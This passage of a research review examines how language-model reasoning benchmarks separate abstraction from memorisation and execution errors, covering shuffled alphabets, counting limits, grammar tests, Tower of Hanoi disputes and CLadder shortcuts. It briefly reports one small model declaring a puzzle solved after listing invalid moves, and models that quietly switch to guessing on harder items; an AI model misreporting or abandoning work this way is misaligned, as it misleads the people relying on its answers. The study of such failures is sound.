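The comparison with people is fairly rough. According to the preprint of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) used only 120 problems because they graded the code-running model's answers by hand. Sampling error on that many problems can reach about 9 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also repeated the question whenever the model declined to answer. Still, the improvement over 21.7% is much too large for either sampling error or the repeated questions to explain.

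Lewis and Mitchell dispute that the problems require counting, since a solver can see that j comes after n without knowing that n is the tenth letter. They add that Hofstadter did not intend these puzzles to involve arithmetic on letter positions. Their argument works well for problems with a step of one, but less well for Hodel and West's step of two, where a solver has to count at least to two. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that the code helped less with fixing and sorting sequences, and that Webb and colleagues did not test it on symbol alphabets.

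The two sides disagree partly about where analogy begins. Webb and colleagues treat finding the positions as preparation for the analogy, like reading the question. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a survey by Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), describes five processes that psychologists include in analogical reasoning, including *rerepresentation*, or redescribing one or both situations so that they match better. Turning letters into numbers is a clear example, and Webb and colleagues themselves compare it to the way people solve insight problems. If rerepresentation is part of analogical reasoning, GPT-4 without code failed at part of the ability and not just at a preliminary step.

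The reply establishes that GPT-4's low score was not due to a complete inability to solve the analogies. Memorized answers can hardly explain how GPT-4 solved problems in an arbitrary alphabet with the help of its code. But the original claim was about what a language model can do by itself, and without tools GPT-4 still often failed to apply a simple rule to a new order of letters.

### Children and a list of symbols

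Children are a useful comparison because they are still learning to reason by analogy. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave five short problems in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models. The alphabets were Latin, Greek and an invented list of keyboard symbols, and the same rules appeared in each.

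| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models scored higher than the children with the Latin alphabet, but all four scored lower than the children with symbols. The children's steady scores make it unlikely that the symbol problems require an advanced skill that only adults have. However, the models could not write out their reasoning, because the researchers limited each answer to 10 tokens.

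Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models for the neighbours of a given letter or symbol. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Trouble finding the next item in a list can't fully explain this drop, and the same is true for GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's study. Llama had trouble with the symbol list in both tasks, so its low score with symbols is weaker evidence about its ability to solve analogies.

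### New symbols or a new order

Unfamiliar symbols alone seem to cause models little trouble. When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately, all the models could repeat letters or symbols in any alphabet. They had difficulty with rules that depend on the alphabet's order, especially "the previous symbol" and "two symbols later". Yang and colleagues' ABA and ABB questions, on which Llama-3-70B scored 95%, also didn't require knowing an alphabet's order.

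Lewis and Mitchell found the same in another kind of problem from the 2023 study. A *digit matrix* is a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing, such as a grid with the rows "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 ?". When they replaced the digits with other symbols, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.2%. They had left out grids in which the digits count upwards, like the example, because the new symbols had no order.

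Moving the gap lowered GPT-4's accuracy far more. In the original problems, the gap was always in the bottom right corner. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid. The drop is a problem for the counting objection, because moving the gap requires no counting and introduces no new symbols. It may have happened because language models produce text from left to right, and a gap at the end turns the puzzle into a sequence to continue.

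Even in the ordinary alphabet, models can do worse in one direction than the other. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of two small models on three-letter strings. Given two solved examples, both largely mastered the successor rule but not the predecessor rule. One of them, a Gemma model, got the changed letter right in only 23.6% of predecessor problems, though it copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time. People write the alphabet forwards far more often than backwards, so the predecessor rule is less familiar to the models even though they know all the letters.

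### How old these results are

The models in this dispute, GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are now several generations old. They answered almost at once, whereas current reasoning models first work through a problem at length, and many can run code. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left reasoning models to later work. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review, still relies on scores from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for its account of letter strings. The 2026 experiment with the predecessor rule used small models and the ordinary alphabet.

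The old scores are poor evidence that current models fail on shuffled alphabets. Reasoning in words helped GPT-4 a little, and using code brought it to about the human level. A new test should report results with and without code, and give the model enough room to reason. If current models score equally well in every alphabet, the drop found in 2024 came from the limits of those models and the way researchers questioned them.

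### Measuring the drop: Γ and Δ

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, turned the matched design into a pair of numbers. The first, Γ (gamma), is the proportion of items a model gets right with the original symbols. The researchers then replace the symbols in every question and answer according to a fixed mapping, and measure accuracy again. They call this second accuracy Γ<sub>M</sub>, and the drop is

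Δ = Γ − Γ<sub>M</sub>

They call Δ (delta) the *memory dependence score*. A model that reasons abstractly should have a Δ near 0, and they take a large Δ as a sign that the model has memorised associations with particular symbols.

For example, in Stevenson and colleagues' results, the Latin alphabet is the original and the list of symbols is the replacement. For GPT-4o, Γ is 0.85 and Γ<sub>M</sub> is 0.48, so Δ is 0.37. For the adults, Γ is 0.88 and Γ<sub>M</sub> is 0.89, so Δ is −0.01.

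One of Ma and colleagues' own tasks is binary addition, with 0 and 1 replaced by letters such as A and B:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 01000110 | 00011111 | 01100101 |
| Remapped | ABAAABBA | AAABBBBB | ABBAABAB |

The rule itself stays in the original symbols, so a model that can add zeros and ones may translate the letters into digits, add them, and translate the result back. It can make a mistake in either translation, even if it has memorised nothing about particular sums.

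The added work of translating symbols can lower a model's score, which is a more general form of the counting objection. Suppose a model adds binary numbers correctly 90% of the time and translates each symbol correctly 99% of the time. The example has 16 symbols in the question and 8 in the answer, so the chance of translating all 24 correctly is 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.79. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, Γ<sub>M</sub> is 0.90 × 0.79, or about 0.71, and Δ is about 0.19. By Ma and colleagues' interpretation, this model depends noticeably on memory, although the whole drop comes from the added work of translation.

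A low Δ is ambiguous too, because a model with a Γ of 0.10 can't have a Δ above 0.10, however much it relies on memory. Δ is therefore informative only alongside Γ, and the two should not be merged into a single ranking.

Designers could test the translation step alone to help tell whether a model fails because it relies on memory or because the new symbols make the task harder. If a model converts strings of A and B to digits almost perfectly and still fails the sums, translation errors are an unlikely explanation. Designers could also state the rule in the new symbols, so that no translation is needed, or compare two equally unfamiliar sets of symbols. Human scores also help, though they would not reveal a difficulty that only models have.

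Ma and colleagues tested commercial models and open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reported persistent weaknesses in arithmetic outside base ten and in symbolic reasoning. They also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap. The results show that these models were sensitive to a change of symbols, but calling that sensitivity "memory dependence" requires further checks.

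### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the same method to arithmetic word problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They then filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test.

Some models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions. Gemma-2-9B scored 87.0% on the originals and an average of 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o hardly changed, scoring 95.0% and 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed that a model's score varied from one version to another. They suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

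Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that chance alone would produce much of this variation. The standard error of a score of 79% on 100 independent questions is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. Gemma's scores on the 50 versions had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so their spread is not evidence of fragile reasoning. The drop in its average is harder to attribute to chance, because its score of 87.0% on the original questions is about 2.6 standard deviations above its average of 79.1% on the new versions. For models with smaller drops, the original 100 questions are too few to distinguish a real difference from luck. New numbers can also make the sums harder, in which case part of a drop comes from the arithmetic rather than from familiarity with the original questions.

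The largest drops came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 96.0% to 77.4%. This is a real weakness in handling irrelevant information, but it can't show that the models had memorised the original questions.

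When the researchers instead added two relevant clauses to the problems, o1-preview scored about 94%, as high as on the shorter ones, while Gemma-2-9B fell to about 42%. The longer problems differ in difficulty from the originals, and the next section discusses failures on longer tasks. But the contrast between the two models shows the risk of drawing conclusions about language models in general from the weaker models in a study.

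### Rules for invented languages

Evidence on the other side comes from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), which tested the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words or letters tend to occur together. The researchers asked GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama to use invented languages, which they described with rules but no examples of correct output. They chose rules that go against the familiar patterns, so that following those patterns would give a wrong answer. They also searched eight large collections of training text and found no relevant copies of their material.

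One experiment compared three prompts for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for ordinary English. The second did too, but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third included the same list and asked the model to write in a new language built from those pairs. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should produce similar numbers of rare pairs.

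They did not. The table shows the median percentage of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list, after the researchers removed text that was not part of the story.

| Model | Ordinary story | List present, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0.0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Including the list had a small effect, and adding the instruction to use it had a very large one. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the second and third requests.

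This is convincing evidence that the first three models responded to the information in the prompt about the letter pairs. But the task requires much less abstraction than a letter-string analogy, because the prompt includes the rule and a model can use the rare pairs without building a consistent language.

The translation tasks were more demanding. They combined unfamiliar vocabulary, word endings and word order, and in one of them the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models' translations matched the answer key exactly, which is hard to explain by copying from the prompt or by familiar letter patterns. Most of the statistical evidence shows only that the outputs were closer to the correct answers than random strings were.

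Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as proof that some abstraction exists, not as a measure of how reliable it is. Their result is therefore compatible with the failures on shuffled alphabets, which came from tests that measured how often a model applies a rule correctly. They also excluded counting from their tasks because people can speak a language without being able to count. This avoided the difficulty that Webb and colleagues blame for GPT-4's failures.

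## Counting, grammars and puzzles: the same rule at greater length

Counting is one complication in the letter-string tests, and some researchers test it on its own. They show a model a row of identical letters, ask how many there are, and lengthen the row until the model miscounts.

Counting is one of several tests that keep the same rule but increase the number of steps. A model may have memorized the answers for 5 or 10 steps, but probably not for every length up to 500. Copying a short fragment also stops helping, because although an induction head can continue a row of a's indefinitely, the row doesn't contain a count to copy.

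The drawback is that a long item tests two abilities at once. The model has to find the rule, or know it already, and then apply it many times without a mistake. A wrong answer does not show which of these failed.

### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define *planning* as deciding which steps to take and *execution* as carrying them out. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, makes independent errors and never corrects them, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p<sup>t</sup>. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37, so even a model that knows the rule perfectly would fail about 63% of items of that length.

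| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the manageable length about ten times greater.

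Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Most of the open models they tried, which had up to 32 billion parameters, almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

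A constant error rate cannot explain this, because the models became less accurate as the task went on. One cause was their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of previous turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for very large models. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 additions. The prompt supplies the rule, so none of these failures can come from missing it.

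### Stable Counting Capacity

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, introduced *Stable Counting Capacity*, the greatest length at which a model can reliably count a row such as "a, a, a, a". They measured it for 126 versions of language models, without tools, as follows:

1. Choose a central length L, starting with 32.
2. Draw 16 random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L, and ask the model to count a row of each length.
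3. Average the sizes of the 16 errors and divide by L.
4. If the result is below 5%, try a larger L. If not, search between the largest L that passed and the smallest that failed.

Every model lost count in texts far shorter than the longest it can accept. Dai and Fan concluded that the models were not applying a counting rule. They proposed that a model has a limited number of internal states that stand for numbers, like fingers used for counting, and that it guesses once these run out.

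The 5% allowance makes this a test of approximate counting, although the researchers draw conclusions about exact counting. A model that always answers 4 too low would pass at L = 100. In a revised version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan dropped both the allowance and the name. They test each length from 1 upwards once, accept only exact answers, and define *counting capacity* as the length beyond which a model is wrong more often than right.

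The median capacity across 205 models was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Two measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little.

#### Why the models lose count

If a model made independent errors at a constant rate, its accuracy would decline slowly as length increased. A model that is right half the time at length 317 would be right 80% of the time at length 102 and 20% of the time at length 736. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 fell from 80% to 20% between lengths 313 and 345, which is too abrupt for the p<sup>t</sup> formula to explain.

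Models that lose count often retain part of the count. When Gemini 3.7 Flash lost count, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right for 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. For six open models, they also fitted a formula that estimates the count from the hidden states. Past the point where a model lost count, the estimates from early layers still rose with the true count, while those from the last layer fell.

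*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on lists of up to 15 common words. A formula fitted to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B gave the right count at least 75% of the time at every length. The model's own answers were right at most 25% of the time at some odd lengths. When it miscounted a list of 11 words, it typically answered 12. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the right count.

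Changing the symbols can greatly affect how far a model counts. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A rule that adds one for each item should not depend on the separator, so this is evidence against a fully abstract counting rule in that model. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the combinations for only 6%.

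#### Reasoning and tools

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. They argue that notes help only when a model can connect them to a place in the input. Identical letters offer no such places, and a model cannot tick them off as a person with a pencil could.

A task with distinct items supports this explanation. When models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased the length they could handle in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

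A one-line program can count the letters without error, but the model must first copy the row into the program. When Dai and Fan asked two models to do this, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. A coding tool therefore removes the limit only if it can read the original text directly.

In the revised version, Dai and Fan no longer present the results as proof that models cannot follow rules. They hypothesize that counting measures the ability to keep a running summary that no single part of the text records. This fits the evidence better, because a model that counts correctly to 300 and fails at 350 has shown a limit on its counting but may still have followed a rule for its first 300 answers.

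### Deciding whether a string fits a grammar

Every model has seen the rule for counting in training. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates a new set of rules for each group of items. The prompt gives a string of symbols and a *context-free grammar*, the type of grammar needed for mirrored strings and brackets of unlimited depth. The model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string.

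One of their small examples has these rules:

- S consists of A followed by B.
- A consists of C followed by D.
- B consists of E followed by F.
- C, D, E and F are the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72.

The string "t43 t51 t66 t72" belongs to the language. Its first two symbols are C and D, which form A, and its last two are E and F, which form B. A and B then form S. Swapping the first two symbols puts D before C, and no rule combines them in that order.

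The test uses 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. A solver may have to try many of the possible ways to split a string. The work for the standard method grows in proportion to the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes about 125 times as much work as a string of 10.

| Model | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
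|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Three small open models | 47.9–48.8% |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, which suggests that they could interpret the question. Accuracy fell quickly as the grammars and strings grew, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, and all the models were near chance on the largest grammars. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the invalid strings were random sequences. The researchers' generator can also make harder invalid strings by slightly editing valid ones, but they did not use these.

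#### Less reasoning on harder problems

As the strings became longer, the number of tokens written rose at first, peaked at about a tenth of the limit, and then fell. A model that followed the standard method would have written much more for longer strings. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models as either applying the grammar or guessing from superficial features, such as the length of the string. The share that applied the grammar fell at about the same string lengths as the number of tokens did.

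OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is reasonable, since guessing would produce the near-chance accuracy observed. The name suggests that the models decided to give up, but the token counts show only that they wrote less.

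RELIC puts the grammar in the prompt, so the model does not have to discover it. The test still measures more than execution, because the model has to choose a method of search and keep to it. Petty and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to models released in 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute about longer problems began in June 2025 with a study by researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase:

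- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In *Checker Jumping*, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.
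- In *Blocks World*, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves. The solver has to move the other N − 1 disks off the largest, move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it, which the researchers called a "collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around 8 disks. As in RELIC, the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had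 plenty of tokens left.

#### A constant error rate can look like a collapse

Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 0.54% of its moves wrong would solve 7 disks 50% of the time, 8 disks 25%, 9 disks 6% and 10 disks 0.4%. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the error rate per move is the same throughout.

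Shojaee and colleagues reply to a related criticism, that the collapse comes from choosing tokens at random. They had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still failed at 8 disks. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not compounding errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. If the chance of an error were the same at every move, the average first mistake would come at about the same point in both. A constant error rate also doesn't explain the decline in written reasoning.

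In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty was in executing the method. Sinha and colleagues reach the same conclusion because failed solutions begin with many correct moves. The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include the reliable execution of steps, while Sinha and colleagues do not think that a failure in execution shows an inability to reason.

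The same experiment is less informative for Checker Jumping. The method in that prompt involves trying possible moves one after another and backtracking at dead ends, without specifying which piece to move. Following it could therefore take far more steps than the solution itself.

The Tower of Hanoi also gives little protection against memorisation. The start and the goal are always the same, so each number of disks gives only one item, and a model could have seen the whole list of moves for small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues present their puzzles as a way to avoid contamination, but they also suggest that models did worse on River Crossing because large examples of it are rarer on the web.

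### Replies about length, impossible items and code

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to the experiments' design. He credits Claude Opus with writing most of the comment.

**Output length.** Some models stopped listing moves, saying they wanted to avoid a very long answer. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000-token limit allows 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. In a corrected version, he acknowledges that the collapse came well before this, at around 8 disks. He suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have.

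This cannot explain illegal moves early in an answer. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with 10 disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves with 7 disks and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept listing invalid moves and then stated that the puzzle was solved.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working in conversation did worse, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

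River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues included such items and marked every answer to them wrong. This is a serious fault in a generated test, and a program that searched for a solution to each item would have caught it. They have since removed those items and respond that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

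Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The solution is long but simple and repetitive, because one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the rule for choosing each move also changes.

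**Answers as code.** Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran only a few trials. The models could produce the rule even though they could not reliably write out the moves, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard example in programming courses.

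Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools with a similar point, comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher wants to test their understanding, not learn the answer. The comparison works less well for the largest puzzles, because a student who explains the method correctly and then makes a mistake in the 300th line of arithmetic has not shown a lack of understanding.

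### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, all 1,048,575 moves, using relatively small models without reasoning. MAKER requests one move at a time. Each request contains only what the model needs for that move, and the model returns the move and the new position of the disks. The system discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as a wrong format, and repeats the request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes.

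If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a model would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. With k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. With k = 4, that chance rises to about 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a particular position, more votes will not help.

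The result shows that language models can be used to get past the failure at 8 disks. But much of the reliability comes from the program around them, which divides the task, counts the votes and passes on the position. MAKER's success therefore doesn't show that a model could solve the puzzle in one attempt, and it doesn't test whether a model can find a rule.

### Finding out which ability failed

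Designers can separate rule-finding from execution by collecting more than a final answer. *LEAD* (2026), which also uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, has models write both the move and the resulting position at each step. This shows whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but updated the position incorrectly. Sinha and colleagues score each step from the model's own previous total, so one early mistake does not make every later step count as wrong.

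Another option is to ask the model to write the rule as a program, as some compression tests do. The model then doesn't have to carry out most of the steps itself, but the task tests abstraction well only if the rule is unfamiliar. A newly generated grammar or string transformation, as in InductionBench, would therefore be more informative than the Tower of Hanoi.

Without such checks, success on long items is easier to interpret than failure. A model that gives exact answers for hundreds of different lengths is much more likely to be using some general procedure than recalling stored answers. A model that fails may lack the rule, or it may have made one slip in a thousand steps. Symbolic Pattern Completion largely avoids this uncertainty because its answers are short.

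## CLadder: answers that can be predicted without the reasoning being tested

CLadder generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. A yes/no answer is too short for a model to lose its place while writing it, but guessing will be right about half the time, and more often if some feature of the question tends to go with "yes". CLadder's questions contain many such features.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. It is named after the *ladder of causation*, computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns how likely Y is among cases with X, *intervention* what happens to Y if someone makes X happen, and *counterfactuals* concern whether Y would have happened without X. More than 20 later evaluations of language models have used CLadder's questions.

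### How the generator builds a question

The generator chooses a *causal graph*, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. It then picks a story to name the variables, samples probabilities and chooses one of ten question types. It computes the answer with a formula for that type and uses templates to turn everything into English. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) prints some complete items. Each starts with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned causes, then gives the graph, the probabilities and the question.

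Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, give a simple example in which an alarm rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The question is whether drinking coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing, and the correct answer is yes.

An audit of CLadder from October 2026 found a shortcut for questions like this one. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, report that two steps answer nearly all of them:

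1. Compare the first two probabilities in the question.
2. If the second is larger, answer yes to "increase" and no to "decrease". If it is smaller, do the opposite.

Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but a solver can ignore the graph and all but the first two probabilities.

### When the comparison is the right calculation

If nothing influences both coffee drinking and the alarm, the difference between 42% and 66% is the causal effect of coffee, and comparing the two numbers is the correct method. The comparison is a shortcut only when a solver makes it without checking the graph.

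The shortcut fails on another item from Yu and Zhou. Among patients not assigned a drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the drug, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol. The shortcut gives yes because 76% is more than 71%, but the correct answer is no.

The first two numbers describe the effect of the drug assignment, not of having a sister. The story also includes an unobserved factor, which may influence both sisters and cholesterol. If the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister (the story is absurd on purpose), the effect of a sister is the change in cholesterol divided by the change in sisters:

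(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

Having a sister therefore lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points. A test of causal reasoning needs many items like this, in which the graph changes the answer.

### Predicting the answers with a random forest

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and tested how well a *random forest* could answer them. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each sort items by a series of simple tests, then vote on the answer. They gave it features such as the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether words like "increase" or "through" appeared. They did not give it a description of the graph.

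The forest, which serves as a simple baseline, got 87% of test questions it had not trained on right. Among the language models that the researchers had not trained on CLadder questions, none scored higher than the forest when answering immediately. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 84%. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 95%.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
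|---|---|---|---|
| Does doing X make Y more likely? | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The same, for those who did X | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| How likely is Y overall? | 93.8% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Do two separate causes of one outcome affect each other? | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Under fixed rules, would Y have happened without X? | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% |

The fourth row shows the clearest fault in the generator. These questions concern *collider bias*, the mistake of inferring that two causes of the same outcome affect each other because they are correlated among cases with that outcome. The correct answer is always that they do not, so the generator sets "yes" or "no" from the wording alone. The answer is "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y, and "yes" if it asks whether X does not affect Y. The question also states a correlation, but the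 generator never uses it to determine the answer.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that language models most likely score high because they learned superficial patterns from CLadder data in their training. Two results in the table cast doubt on this. GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% of the collider questions right, even though their pattern is the easiest to learn. On the questions with fixed rules, GPT-5.5 got 94.0% right while the forest did no better than chance, so the forest's features cannot explain that success. A model could still have learned patterns that these features do not capture.

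The forest's features also reflect some causal knowledge, because the researchers chose them. One feature compares the first two probabilities, which is the right calculation for some graphs. The forest uses this comparison regardless of the graph, so part of its 87% score comes from a correct method. That score is still a good reason not to treat a similar one as evidence of formal causal reasoning.

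### Training language models on CLadder

To test the effect of exposure to CLadder, Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on its public questions. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the newly generated questions. After 2,000 training examples, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which the researchers consider a sign of superficial learning.

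The experiment shows that exposure to examples is enough for a high score, but it doesn't show what the models learned from them, which could include the correct formulas as well as the shortcuts. For some question types, the generator can make very few different items (only 74 for one type), so some test questions may also have been in the public files.

Commercial models have plausibly seen CLadder questions. Jin and colleagues published 41,748 of them, and copies have spread across many public repositories. The audit also cites a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. Newer models have scored steadily higher, which could be because they have seen more copies or because they reason better.

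GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% when it answered immediately and 94.7% when it reasoned first. On questions about correlation, its score rose from 70.5% to 94.2%. Exposure during training cannot alone explain these gains, because the training data was the same in both cases. The model may have used the extra text to calculate, which would explain the gains, but it could also have used it to apply a learned shortcut more carefully.

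### Removing information that the answer needs

If a question omits information needed to answer it, a correct method can no longer solve it, so a high score must come from something else. Clarke and colleagues removed the sentence about a self-contained world from the questions, then the description of the graph, then both. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

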